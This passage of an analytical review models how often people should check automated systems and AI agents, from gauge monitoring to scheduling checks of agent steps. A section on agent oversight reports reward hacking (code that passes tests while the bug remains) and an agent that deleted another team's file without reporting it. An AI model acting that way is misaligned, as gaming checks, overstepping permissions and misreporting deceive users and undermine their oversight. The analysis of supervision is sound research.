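In the flight simulation, a look required only attention and effort from participants. In Sheridan and Rouse's prediction task, every sample had an explicit price, and participants made the opposite mistake of avoiding long intervals between samples.

Long intervals can be optimal in such a task because an old reading eventually becomes worthless, and after that the predictions get no worse. For a simpler signal than theirs, whose autocorrelation falls as e^(−τ/θ), the average squared error a time τ after a sample is σ²(1 − e^(−2τ/θ)), where σ² is the variance of the signal. If each sample costs c, the cost per unit of time is

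σ² + [c − (σ²θ/2)(1 − e^(−2T/θ))]/T

This closely resembles the formula for the detection window. If c is more than σ²θ/2, the best policy is to never sample and always predict the average. If θ is one minute and c is half of that limit, the best interval is 50 seconds. At 90% of the limit, the best interval is almost two minutes, and sampling every 30 seconds gives a loss 29% higher than necessary, which is worse than not sampling at all.

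This result and the gauge experiments together make it unlikely that people generally check too little. The results may differ because every sample in Sheridan and Rouse's task gives the participant new information about the signal, whereas 97 in 100 looks at the gauges, with two failures per block, find no failure. Sheridan and Rouse's participants also had no second task competing for their attention. Nobody has varied these two factors separately in the same task, so it is not clear which matters more.

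In *Multitasking in Driving as Optimal Adaptation*, Jokinen et al. (2021) take a related approach to driving. They argue that drivers weigh the probable consequences of switching between the road and another task rather than follow fixed rules. They cite an earlier model in which drivers adjust the length of their glances away from the road, between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds, depending on the traffic. Such a model can explain why a driver looks back when they do, but it can be used to judge that timing only if its costs are not estimated from the driver's own glances.

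### Several displays that fail at different rates

An operator with several automated systems has to decide which to check as well as how often. In *Self-initiated and respondent actions in a simulated control task*, Bitan and Meyer (2007) had people monitor three stations that needed intervention at different rates. Warnings sometimes indicated that a station needed attention, and people could also inspect stations on their own initiative. Participants adapted to the relative rates, and their reliance on the warnings depended on the warnings' quality.

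Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, found much less adaptation. They tracked the eyes of 96 people monitoring three automated displays with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. Participants spread their attention about equally over the three displays throughout the experiment. They detected failures at about the same rate on each display, but at a lower rate when the workload was high. They overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms.

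Foroughi and colleagues conclude that people who monitor several displays trust or distrust the whole system by default. Whether they should spread their attention evenly depends on how the losses arise. If all three displays handle the same number of events, the one that is 70% reliable fails six times as often as the one that is 95% reliable. If the loss from a failure grows the longer it goes unnoticed, the square-root rule gives the less reliable display about 2.4 times as many looks.

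With a fixed detection window of w seconds and perfect looks, a look less than w seconds after the last one is not worth making, because any new failure can still be caught when the w seconds are up. After that, a look is worth λLw, so the Whittle index is a single step from zero to λLw. An operator who has time to look at every display once per window should therefore treat all three alike, as the participants did. An operator with less time should prioritize checking the 70% display once per window and give the 95% display only the looks left over.

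This may explain part of the difference between the two experiments, but Bitan and Meyer's participants also had a more direct reason to adapt. Their stations differed in how often they required an action, and participants noticed this each time they acted. The displays in the later study differed only in how often the automation was wrong, which is harder to learn from a few failures.

### Checking a computer's diagnosis

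Checking a more complex system involves several readings, and a person may take only some of them. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey measured how thoroughly people checked a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something went wrong, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. To verify the diagnosis, participants had to click on the relevant tank levels, flow rates or graphs, each of which then stayed visible for ten seconds. The researchers used the clicks to track what each person had checked.

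Confirming or rejecting each diagnosis required a particular set of readings, usually two to four in the later version of the task used in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012). A participant's score was the share of these readings that they looked at before ordering the repair.

Bahner and colleagues analysed data from 23 engineering students, who worked through 14 faults in 100 minutes. The aid gave no alarm for two of the faults and a wrong diagnosis for the last one. On average, participants looked at 60% of the necessary readings. At the last fault, 74% of them ordered the wrong repair. These participants had already checked less during the first nine faults, when the aid had always been right. They had looked at 49% of the necessary readings, compared with 89% for those who later rejected the wrong diagnosis.

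But a fifth of those who ordered the wrong repair had looked at every reading they needed to reject it. Manzey and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen. A person may notice that the readings contradict the aid and trust the aid anyway, or may look at the readings without taking them in. More frequent checks might help someone who fails to take the readings in, but not someone who always trusts the aid over them.

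The results for missed alarms were less clear. During training, about half of the participants worked with an aid that failed to report two of ten faults. The others had only heard that the aid could fail. In the two minutes before a fault, the participants who had experienced failures clicked on 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 for the others. When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 18% of those who had experienced failures overlooked the fault, compared with 80% of the others. When it missed a second fault, the figures were 18% and 22%.

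However, participants who found the first of these faults had not made significantly more checks beforehand than those who missed it. With 23 people and one event, a real difference could easily go undetected. What people looked at may also have mattered more than how often they clicked.

Experiencing missed alarms did not make participants verify diagnoses more thoroughly. In an earlier study by Manzey's group, people who had seen wrong diagnoses verified later ones more carefully but did not watch more closely for missed alarms. People in these experiments seem to have estimated the aid's reliability separately for alarms and diagnoses, as they should if the two kinds of failure have different causes.

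Manzey and colleagues also found that a failure of the aid affected participants more strongly than a period of reliable work. This stronger reaction need not be a bias. Suppose someone starts with no opinion about the aid and sees 20 correct diagnoses. A standard estimate of the chance that the next one is wrong is 1/22, or 4.5%. One more correct diagnosis lowers this to 4.3%, while a wrong one raises it to 8.7%.

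An important limitation of the benchmark in these studies is that it treats complete verification as the right amount, however much time or effort it takes. By the last fault, participants had seen about 20 diagnoses from the aid, all of them correct. In the 2012 version of the task, a repair takes 60 seconds, and the warning light stays red if it was the wrong one. If a diagnosis has a 4.5% chance of being wrong, and a wrong repair wastes only those 60 seconds, verifying the diagnosis saves 2.7 seconds on average. Few people could click on several readings and interpret them in that time.

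By this calculation, many participants who skipped some of the readings were using their time well, even though the experimenters had warned them to cross-check. But if a wrong repair does lasting damage as bad as losing ten minutes of work, verification is worth up to 27 seconds, and most people should check every reading.

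## A user confirming the steps of an AI agent

The user of an AI agent has to decide when to check a long chain of steps. An agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task step by step, for instance by clicking through a website to book a hotel. If it picks the wrong date in the third step, it usually carries on, and the user finds out only by checking. The mistake stays in the work and spoils the steps that follow, so the loss grows until someone checks, as it does with a failed standby generator. In the flight simulation, by contrast, a gauge malfunction ended after ten seconds whether or not anyone noticed.

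Most agents ask the user to check only the finished result. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) treat the timing of earlier checks as an inspection problem. They took the idea from reliability engineering but measure every loss in the user's time.

### How users handle an agent's mistakes

Zhou and colleagues began by watching eight people use three existing agents. Each person did five tasks, including booking a hotel, filling an online cart with pizza ingredients and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Participants checked every step of the first task, but saw the result only at the end for the other four.

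Participants mostly followed the same four stages. They first confirmed whether the final screen matched what they had asked for. If it didn't, they diagnosed the problem by going through the agent's steps from the beginning until they found the first wrong one. They then corrected the agent by explaining the mistake, and waited while it redid the work from that step on. All 40 trials included confirmation, 35 reached diagnosis and 33 reached correction.

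The most common mistake was a mismatch between what the agent reported and what it did. In one case, the agent's log recorded a click on July 4, but the screenshot showed July 9. A user who reads only the log cannot find such an error. In five trials, participants failed to identify a mistake. Three of these were in a cooking game, where participants could see that something had gone wrong but expected the agent to recover, so they overlooked the step where the problem started.

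Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end. One agent let users interrupt it at any time, but six participants were still unsure when to look. Checking every step did not solve the problem either, and one participant would rather have done the task alone.

### The expected time between checks

The model turns the four stages into a calculation. A task has N steps, and the agent gets step m right with probability pₘ if all earlier steps are right. After the first mistake, the work stays wrong until the user finds it. A check takes time c, examining one past step during diagnosis takes d, and redoing one step takes r. The time to explain a correction can be left out, because the user has to correct every mistake under any schedule.

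Let i be the last step the user has confirmed, and suppose the next check comes after step j. If the first mistake is at step m, the user examines m − i steps to find it and the agent redoes j − m + 1 steps. The expected time from step i to the end of the task is then

T(i, j) = c + P(no mistake) × V(j) + sum over m from i + 1 to j of P(first mistake at m) × [(m − i)d + (j − m + 1)r + V(m − 1)]

Here V(i) is the smallest value of T(i, j) over all possible j, and V(N) is zero. Dynamic programming computes these values by working backward from the final check.

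The calculation assumes that a check never misses a mistake and that the user never returns to a step they have confirmed. A missed mistake is worse here than a missed failure in a generator, because the next test of the generator may still detect the failure, while a user who wrongly confirms step 6 will look for later trouble only from step 7 onward. The model is pessimistic about corrections, since it assumes a step is as likely to fail after the user has explained the mistake as before.

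For a long task with a small, constant chance q of a mistake at each step, the recursion leads back to the square-root rule. With a check every n steps, a mistake is equally likely to fall anywhere between two checks, so diagnosis and redoing together take (d + r)(n + 1)/2 on average. The time per step is about

c/n + q(d + r)(n + 1)/2

which is smallest when n = √(2c/(q(d + r))). The sum d + r takes the place of the loss rate k. In a simulated image-editing task, Zhou and colleagues set c to 10 seconds, d to 3, r to 10 and the success rate to 91% per step. The formula gives a check every 4.1 steps, and for a very long task the exact best interval is four.

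Checking every two steps instead of every four adds 20% to the time spent on checks, diagnosis and redoing, and checking every eight adds 24%. If the total also includes the ten seconds the agent takes for its first attempt at each step, the increases are 8% and 9%. Like the generator's owner, the user loses little time by checking somewhat more or less often than the best interval.

### A five-step task

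Zhou and colleagues illustrate the method with a five-step task whose steps succeed with probabilities 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. A check takes one unit of time, as does diagnosing a step or redoing one.

If only the fifth step remains, the user checks it, and with probability 0.15 has to diagnose it, have it redone and check again. The expected time is V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + V(4)), so V(4) is about 1.53 units. With the last two steps remaining, checking after each takes 3.06 units on average and checking only at the end takes 2.39, so the user should wait. Repeating this calculation back to the first step gives these results, assuming that the user follows the best schedule after the first check.

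| First check after step | Chance that a mistake has occurred | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 7.7 |
| 2 | 51% | 7.5 |
| 3 | 56% | 7.9 |
| 4 | 63% | 8.4 |
| 5 | 68% | 8.9 |

The best plan is to check after step 2 and, if there is no mistake, only once more, after step 5. A user who checks after every step needs 9.0 units on average, and one who always checks only at the end, even after finding a mistake, needs 9.7. If we add five units for the agent's first run, the best plan takes 10% less time than checking every step and 15% less than checking only at the end.

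The plan changes when the user finds a mistake. If step 1 was right and step 2 was wrong, the next check comes after step 3. The user would follow exactly the same plan by checking whenever their belief that a mistake has occurred passes one third, plus the compulsory check at the end. The factory generator's threshold was only 2%, because a check there cost a fifth as much as an hour of undetected failure and failures were rare. Here a check takes as long as redoing a step, and the agent fails so often that a lower threshold would make the user check almost constantly.

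### The test with 48 participants

To test the model, Zhou and colleagues had 48 people supervise a simulated agent that shopped for supplies, edited images and played the cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with the model's checks and once with a check only at the end. The tasks had between 8 and 16 steps. The model used success rates of 87.5% to 93% per step, and its times for checking and diagnosis came from a pilot study with ten people.

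Tasks took 265 seconds on average with a check only at the end and 229 seconds, or 13.54% less, with intermediate checks. The reduction was 17% for shopping, 16% for the game and 7% for image editing. Afterwards, 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks and seven preferred checking at the end. About three-quarters disagreed that the extra checks had disrupted their work.

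The time saved depended heavily on where the agent made its mistake. Intermediate checks cut the time by about 29% when the mistake came early and by 2% when it came in the middle. They added 4.5% to the time when it came late, because the earlier checks had found nothing and little work needed redoing. The average saving therefore depends partly on how often the researchers put the mistake near the start.

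Every trial compared in the experiment also contained exactly one mistake. At the success rates in the model, about a third of runs would have no mistake, and intermediate checks would only take up time. Some runs would have two or more, which would favour the checks. The experiment shows that the schedule helps when a run has one mistake, but the saving over a mixture of real runs could be larger or smaller.

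Checking at the end was also the only alternative that participants tried. In a simulation with the same settings, Zhou and colleagues compared the model's schedule with checks at random steps. Too few or too many random checks added a lot of time, but with the right number, the random schedule was only slightly slower than the model's. The number of checks seems to matter more than their exact positions, so a simple rule such as "check every four steps" might have done almost as well with real people.

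The experiment's main limitation for judging how people check is that the system decided when participants looked. It therefore doesn't show when they would have checked unprompted, or whether that would have been too often or too seldom. Their comments give a hint, since they wanted more checks on important tasks, such as planning a trip, and fewer on tasks they considered easy. More checks on important tasks make sense because mistakes there do more harm. But many participants considered shopping trivial, although the agent failed at it more often per step than at the other tasks.

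The model also accounts only for time. If an agent sends an email to the wrong person or permanently deletes a file, redoing the step does not undo the harm. The detection window is zero, so a check is useful only before the step. Zhou and colleagues suggest compulsory checks before such actions, whatever the agent's success rate, but leave this for later work.

The paper's reliability figures for agents are out of date. It cites benchmarks on which models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 completed between 30% and 60% of tasks, and current agents do far better. The method still applies, but more reliable agents need checking less often. With the times from the image-editing simulation, the best interval between checks rises from four steps at a success rate of 91% to 12 at 99% and 39 at 99.9%. At 99%, the simulated 16-step task needs only the final check, but an agent that works through hundreds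 of steps would still need checks along the way.

### When each review costs more than the last

In the experiment, the average check was 38% shorter when users checked at intermediate points than when they checked only at the end, because they had to consider only the latest steps. Some work is harder to check in parts. For example, someone reviewing a growing report may have to reread it from the beginning each time to judge whether the new part fits.

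Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, model an agent that produces a piece of work in T stages and a person who reviews it K times. The agent doesn't fully know what the person wants. The expected error in each new stage grows with the number of stages since the last review, and a review removes a fixed share of the error in the stages it covers. Reviews take more effort as more work is completed. Luo and Ding prove that in the best schedule, the gaps before successive reviews never shrink.

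To see why, suppose the agent works for five stages before one review and three before the next. If the person swaps the two gaps, the total error stays the same, because it depends only on how long each gap is. But the review between them now comes two stages earlier, when there is less to read, so it takes less work. Any schedule in which a shorter gap follows a longer one can therefore be improved. The result doesn't cover the stages after the last review, which nobody checks.

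For an ageing generator, the best gaps between checks get shorter because the failure rate rises while the burden of a check stays the same. Luo and Ding instead assume that the burden rises and that errors build up in the same way after every review. In one task, reviews could become more burdensome and mistakes more frequent. By Keller's density rule, the gap at any point is roughly √(2c/(λk)), using the values of c, λ and k at that point. If a review becomes four times as burdensome, the gap doubles, but if mistakes also become four times as frequent, the gap doesn't change.

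Simulations by Zhou and colleagues support this. When they steadily raised the time per check from 5 seconds at the first step to 12.5 at the sixteenth, the best checks moved further apart toward the end. When they instead made four steps in the middle of the task unusually likely to fail, the best checks moved closer together there.

If reviewers read only what is new, there is no longer a reason for the gaps between reviews to grow, because the total amount they read depends only on when the last review takes place. Luo and Ding prove that when reviews take almost no effort, the best gaps differ by at most one stage. The same holds here once the time of the last review is fixed.

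The benefit of uneven gaps is also modest in their own formula. Suppose a task has ten stages and three reviews, each of which removes 80% of the error. One unit of loss is the error that one more stage without a review adds, and each extra stage adds 0.4 units to the penalty the formula assigns to a review. The combined loss is lowest with reviews after stages 1, 4 and 9. Almost evenly spaced reviews, after stages 2, 5 and 8, raise it by 9%.

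Luo and Ding tried six schedules on two kinds of work. In one experiment, an agent wrote the related-work sections of 40 machine-learning papers from only their titles and abstracts. In the other, it built ten web pages from a short request. Language models also played the human reviewer, who knew what the result should look like, and the judge, who scored the results from 1 to 10.

| Reviews after stages | Related work: score | Related work: tokens read by reviewer | Web pages: score | Web pages: review cost (sum of stages) |
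|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.93 | 0 | 4.36 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4.86 | 511 | 6.21 | 6 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 4.94 | 819 | 7.74 | 10 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 5.06 | 1,122 | 7.04 | 14 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 5.01 | 1,180 | 7.56 | 15 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 5.05 | 1,797 | 6.58 | 24 |

Any review was clearly better than none. For the related-work sections, the scores of the five schedules with reviews differ by no more than 0.2 points, which is within the sampling error. The later schedules look worse almost entirely because the reviewer had more to read, which follows from how Luo and Ding measure cost. The web pages give somewhat stronger evidence against late review, since reviewing after stages 7, 8 and 9 led to poorer pages at a higher cost than reviewing after stages 1, 3 and 6. But the nearly even schedule scored higher than one of the two with growing gaps.

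Luo and Ding write that these experiments inspired the theorem, so the experiments are not an independent test of it. They also provide little evidence about people, because a language model does not get tired or skim the parts it has read before, and nobody measured how long each review would take a person.

### Mistakes that come in clusters

Zhou and colleagues assume that, as long as the work is right so far, the chance of a mistake at the next step does not depend on the agent's earlier performance. Agents may not behave this way. One that misreads a failing test may edit the wrong file, and the misleading result can lead it to another wrong conclusion.

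Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, tested whether past incidents help to predict later ones. They used a Hawkes process, a model in which each incident raises the rate of further incidents for a while and the effect then fades:

λ(t) = μ + sum over past incidents of φ(time since the incident)

Here μ is the rate without any recent incident, and φ is a function that falls toward zero. The comparison model had the same information about the task but ignored past incidents.

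The first data set came from coding agents working on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Yan and colleagues fitted the models to some of the sessions and tested them on 78 others, which contained 52 incidents. Using the history of incidents raised the log likelihood by about 10 (90% interval 3 to 18). The log likelihood is a score that is higher when a model gives more probability to what happened, and this increase is equivalent to giving each of the 52 incidents about 21% more probability on average. In the second data set, with 270 failures in 9,017 decisions, the improvement was about 15% per failure.

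These gains are real but small, and Yan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. They chose the sessions rather than sampling them at random, and the labels that mark a step as an incident are provisional. Mistakes may also cluster without one causing the next, because some sessions may be harder than others in ways the models do not capture. This makes little difference to when to check, since a recent mistake is a reason to expect more in either case. It does affect what a check achieves, because correcting a mistake prevents later ones only if that mistake would have caused them.

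Clustering of mistakes can justify longer gaps between checks as well as shorter ones. Suppose an agent makes four mistakes per 100 steps on average. If they always come in bursts of four, a burst starts only once per 100 steps on average, and a single check can find the whole burst. By the square-root rule, the user can wait twice as long between checks during quiet periods as if the mistakes occurred separately, provided a burst does no more harm per step than a single mistake. After finding a mistake, the user should check more often until the burst has passed.

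Yan and colleagues also modelled when a person should take over from an agent and when they should hand the work back. In the simulations that began with the agent in charge, the person was in control 46% of the time at the standard strength of clustering, 1% when clustering was half as strong, and 74% when it was one and a half times as strong. Raising the cost of human work from 25% below its standard value to 25% above it cut the person's share from 76% to 14% in these simulations, and from almost 100% to 19% in those that began with the person in charge. Under the square-root rule, the same change in the cost of a check would lengthen the interval between checks by only 29%. The decision to take over appears more sensitive to cost than the decision to check, at least in this simulation, whose rules for how supervision reduces incidents are assumptions.

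However, the model assumes that the supervisor learns of each incident promptly, so the incidents are not hidden failures and the model can't be used to decide how often to check for them. Yan and colleagues note that incidents could pile up before anyone takes over if detection is delayed, and they leave this problem for future work. A supervisor who learns of mistakes only by checking would have to estimate both the current rate of mistakes and how many have happened since the last check.

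### Lengthening and resetting the interval

A simpler way to deal with clusters is to lengthen the interval after each good check and shorten it after a bad one. *Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) applies this heuristic to coding agents. Its system first checks the agent after five steps. If the agent is on track or has made only a minor slip, the interval grows by two steps, up to 20. If the agent is in serious trouble, for example because it keeps repeating a failed approach, the system discards the agent's next action and resets the interval to five.

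If every check gives a good result, the user checks after steps 5, 12, 21 and 32. The gaps grow as in Luo and Ding's schedule, but here they grow because each good result makes it more likely that this particular run is going well, much as months without a failure lower the generator owner's estimate of λ.

The checker in Cadence is itself a language model. On 300 programming problems, one agent solved 17% without supervision, 34% when an ordinary monitor gave it advice every five steps and 42% with Cadence. Most of the advantage over the ordinary monitor came from how Cadence responds after a check. When Wang and colleagues kept its two kinds of response but fixed the interval at five steps, the agent still solved 42%. The adaptive schedule reduced the number of checks per problem by about a quarter, from 8.0 to 5.9.

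A fixed interval of three steps solved 46% of the problems with 12.5 checks per problem, though the improvement over the adaptive schedule could easily be due to chance. If a check is a small burden compared with an unsolved problem, checking more often may be the better choice. Cadence cannot determine whether it is, because its starting interval and growth step are not based on weighing these burdens. These settings do seem to matter, since the share of solved problems fell from 42% to 34% when the interval grew by six steps after each good check instead of two.

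An earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues shows why one checking interval does not suit every run. They divided the problems into those that an agent could solve unsupervised and those it couldn't. On the first group, it solved at least 88% whether the monitor checked every three steps or every 15. On the second, it solved 24% with checks every three steps and 14% with checks every 15. Nobody knows beforehand which group a new problem belongs to, so this has to be inferred from the early checks. But 23 of the 284 failures with Cadence that the researchers analysed happened because the agent finished before the first check.

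These results come from a checker that costs a fraction of a cent to a few cents and isn't disrupted by interruptions. A person's time costs more, and interrupting someone every five steps can make them lose track of what they were doing, so the best starting interval for a person is probably longer.

### Agents that cheat at different rates

Some mistakes are especially hard to see because the work appears finished. An agent cheats, or "reward hacks", when it meets the test of success without doing the job properly. For example, a programmer may ask for a bug fix and receive code that passes the tests while the bug remains.

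The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, compares the share of runs in which agents cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

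The highest rate is 78 times the lowest. If a check took the same effort for both agents and an undetected cheat did the same harm per day, the square-root rule would make the intervals between checks differ by a factor of √78, or about nine. A user who checks Gemini 3.8 Flash once a day would then check GPT-6.2 Astra about every nine days.

This comparison assumes that a cheat goes on doing harm until someone finds it, as bad code does when other code builds on it. If each run is a separate job and the user can prevent the harm only by checking that run before using the result, the user should check every run when the chance of cheating times the harm exceeds the cost of a check, and none otherwise, rather than calculate an interval. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, checking is worthwhile if the harm from a cheat is more than 1.6 times the cost of a check. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the threshold is 125 times.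 A user might reasonably never check GPT-6.2 Astra's meeting summaries but should check every change it makes to a payroll system.

The rates may not carry over to real use. A user's work is unlikely to have the same mixture of tasks as Gray Swan's 25 scenarios, and an agent can take a shortcut only if the task offers one. Low rates are also hard to measure precisely. In a test of 500 runs, a rate of 0.8% would mean four cases of cheating, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 2%. The best interval between checks depends on the square root of the rate, so it would be uncertain by at most a factor of two in either direction.

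Cheating can be hard to detect. The US standards agency NIST warns that its counts show what its transcript-reading tool detected, and are not an absolute claim about how any model behaves. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, treats the rates from its automated monitor as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that human inspection can be unreliable too, and avoids the problem by building known loopholes into the tasks, so that a program can detect whether an agent has used them. This method doesn't work for real tasks, where nobody has planted loopholes. Under the formula for imperfect tests, if each check has an independent 50% chance of missing a cheat, the best interval between checks is about 40% shorter than it would be with perfect checks.

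The assumption that every failure does equal harm is also unsafe. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports from users whose agents misbehaved, only a small share of which involve cheating. A language model rated 41% of the reports as harmless and 3% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. The reports are unverified, and nobody knows how many uses went well, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate. But they suggest that the harm varies enormously between incidents. Under the square-root rule, an agent that misbehaves a tenth as often as another but does ten times the harm each time needs checks just as often.

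Behavior on minor tasks may also be a poor guide to behavior on important ones. The title of an article by Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, expresses the worry that such cheating signals problems in higher-stakes settings. An agent could equally be more careful when a task is obviously important, and the published rates do not show which is true for a particular user.

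Zhou and colleagues recommend estimating an agent's success rates from its record in actual use, starting from the benchmark figure and updating it after each success or failure. When failures are hidden, the user also needs to make a few random checks, as the gear machine's owner did. Otherwise, every undetected cheat would count as a success and make later checks rarer.

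## One failing gauge under the classical and the inspection models

For the same gauge, the classical and inspection models give intervals between looks ranging from 4.5 seconds to half an hour. The models take different factors into account, so comparing them requires an example that supplies every model's inputs.

Suppose the automatic controller of the pressure vessel fails once in 50 hours on average (λ = 0.02 per hour). The failure is sudden, and the pressure stays wrong until someone looks. The wrong pressure reduces the value of the output by $200 an hour (k). A look takes two seconds, which costs 2 cents (c) at a wage of $36 an hour. It always reveals any failure, and the operator then corrects the fault at once.

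### From bandwidth to belief

While the controller works, the pointer wobbles slightly, with a bandwidth of 0.05 Hz, so an operator following Senders's rule would look at it every ten seconds. Bandwidth is the rule's only input, so the interval doesn't depend on how much a failure costs or how often the controller fails.

The rule can't be applied to the failure itself, because the failure has no finite bandwidth. A sudden, lasting jump contains some movement at every frequency, so no finite rate of looking can reconstruct it exactly. But the operator doesn't need to reconstruct it. One look at any later time will find the failure, and the timing of that look matters because it determines how much product has been wasted by then.

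Senders's formula for the information in a look, log₂(A/E) bits, has a similar gap. If the controller holds the pointer so steady that its movement A is no larger than the error E the operator tolerates, a look provides no information by this formula, even though looking is the only way to learn whether the controller still works.

Senders and colleagues came closer by proposing that an operator look once the chance of trouble passes a threshold. An operator who accepts a 1% risk that the controller has failed can wait 30 minutes between looks, and one who accepts 0.1% can wait 3 minutes, but the analyst has to choose the acceptable risk.

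Sheridan bases this choice on costs. When the only possible states are "working" and "failed", the expected value of a check is the believed probability of failure times the loss that finding the failure would avoid. That loss depends on what would happen without the check.

Suppose a failure that the operator doesn't look for is discovered at the end of the shift, four hours later. Finding it now saves $800, so a 2-cent look is worthwhile once the operator's belief that the gauge has failed passes 0.0025%, which takes 4.5 seconds. An operator who followed this rule would spend almost half their time on one gauge, at a cost of $16 an hour. The rule overvalues each look because it counts four hours of losses, most of which the next look would have prevented anyway.

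Sheridan and Rouse avoided this problem in their prediction task, because they scored the sampling cost and the squared error as averages over time. In the simplified version of that task, the expected error was σ²(1 − e^(−2τ/θ)). For the gauge, the expected loss per hour a time τ after a look is

k(1 − e^(−λτ))

This is the same expression with k in place of σ² and λ in place of 2/θ. A drifting quantity and a failing controller therefore pose the same mathematical problem. (Sheridan and Rouse's own signal was smoother, so its error grew more slowly at first, and the match with their task is only approximate.) With a look every T hours, the gauge's average cost per hour is

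k + [c − (k/λ)(1 − e^(−λT))]/T

and setting the derivative to zero gives

(k/λ)(1 − (1 + λT)e^(−λT)) = c

The left side is the Whittle index of a device that a check restores, so Sheridan's supervisor looks exactly when the index reaches the cost of a look. Multiplying both sides by λe^(λT)/k turns the equation into

e^(λT) − 1 − λT = (λc/k)e^(λT)

which is Barlow, Hunter and Proschan's condition except for the last factor. That factor appears because their calculation stops when one failure comes to light, whereas Sheridan's supervisor carries on. For the gauge it is 1.002, so the two models agree almost perfectly. Both give a look every six minutes, when the belief reaches 0.2%, at a cost of 40 cents an hour.

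### What hints and other gauges add

The POMDP gives the same six-minute interval if the operator learns nothing between looks. But a failed controller might also change the sound of a pump. Suppose an odd sound is ten times as likely after a failure as before one. Hearing it three minutes after a look raises the operator's belief that the controller has failed from 0.1% to 1%. That is five times the threshold, so the operator should look at once.

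This makes the POMDP harder to use as a standard for people. Two operators who checked the gauge at the same moment may have received different hints since, and their next checks would then be due at different times. To judge them, an analyst has to know which hints each one received.

The Whittle index becomes useful when the operator has several gauges. Suppose there are ten like this one and the operator can spare one look a minute. The operator can then check each gauge only every ten minutes instead of every six, which is the best the job allows. At that interval the index is 5.6 cents, so a look is worth almost three times what it costs in wages, and the employer should free more of the operator's time.

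The table compares the models by what they need and what they leave out. The costs are for one gauge, without hints.

| Model | Inputs | Interval between looks | Cost per hour | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senders, bandwidth | Pointer's bandwidth | 10 seconds | $7.21 | Failure rate, loss, cost of a look |
| Senders, accepted risk | λ and an accepted risk of 1% | 30 minutes | $1.04 | Where the accepted risk comes from |
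| Sheridan, look now or never | λ, c and the loss that a look would save | 4.5 seconds | $16.00 | The chance to look a little later |
| Sheridan, average over time | λ, c, k | 6 minutes | $0.40 | Hints, other gauges |
| Inspection model | λ, c, k | 6 minutes | $0.40 | Hints, other gauges |
| POMDP | λ, c, k and the probability of each hint | 6 minutes, or sooner after a hint | $0.40 | Which hints the operator noticed |
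| Whittle index | λ and k for every gauge, number of looks available | 10 minutes with ten gauges | $0.45 | Looks that tie up the operator |

### Measuring the inputs

Every model in the table gives an interval or a threshold convertible to one, so requiring a definite number rules out none of them. They differ more in whether an analyst can measure the inputs without using the behavior being judged.

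Bandwidth is the easiest input to measure, because a recording of the pointer is enough to calculate it, but it is the wrong quantity for a sudden failure. For the other models, the hardest input to measure is the cost of a look. That cost is at least two seconds of the operator's wages, and it can be higher because a look can also make the operator lose their place in another task.

By the square-root rule, looking every 12 minutes is optimal if each look takes eight seconds of the operator's time, worth 8 cents, instead of two seconds. Recovering from an interruption could easily take that long, so the analyst has to measure the recovery time before calling 12 minutes too long.

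The Whittle index avoids this difficulty, as does the comparison between tasks in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, but both require the analyst to know every important use of the operator's attention.

### How much a long interval proves

The remaining criterion is whether a benchmark separates good monitors from bad ones. Because the cost curve is flat near its minimum, a manager can schedule checks at a convenient interval. Checking every five minutes instead of every six adds less than a cent an hour, and checking every ten minutes adds about 5 cents.

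The same flatness means that an operator accused of complacency may have added little cost. Looking every 12 minutes instead of every 6 raises the cost from 40 to 50 cents an hour, or by $200 over a working year of 2,000 hours. An observer could see in a single eight-hour shift that the operator looked about 40 times instead of 80. Detecting the added cost in the records of losses would take far longer, because failures are rare and their costs vary. An analyst would need more than 5,000 hours of records for each of two operators to distinguish a difference of 10 cents an hour from chance.

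The same behavior looks much worse when measured by detection delay, which doubles from three minutes to six. An experimenter who measured nothing else would report a large effect on performance. But the operator also checks the gauge half as often, which offsets half of the extra loss. The definition of complacency that Parasuraman and Manzey use requires an effect on performance, and the effect here is large or small depending on whether performance includes the operator's other work.

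Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973), in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, showed how common flat optima are. They studied experiments in which people earn money for correct judgments and choose how sure they must be before giving a particular answer. In a simple case with equal payoffs for both answers, the best cutoff is a probability of one half, but any cutoff between a quarter and three-quarters loses at most about 8% of the best possible earnings. Even picking a new cutoff at random on every trial loses only about 11%.

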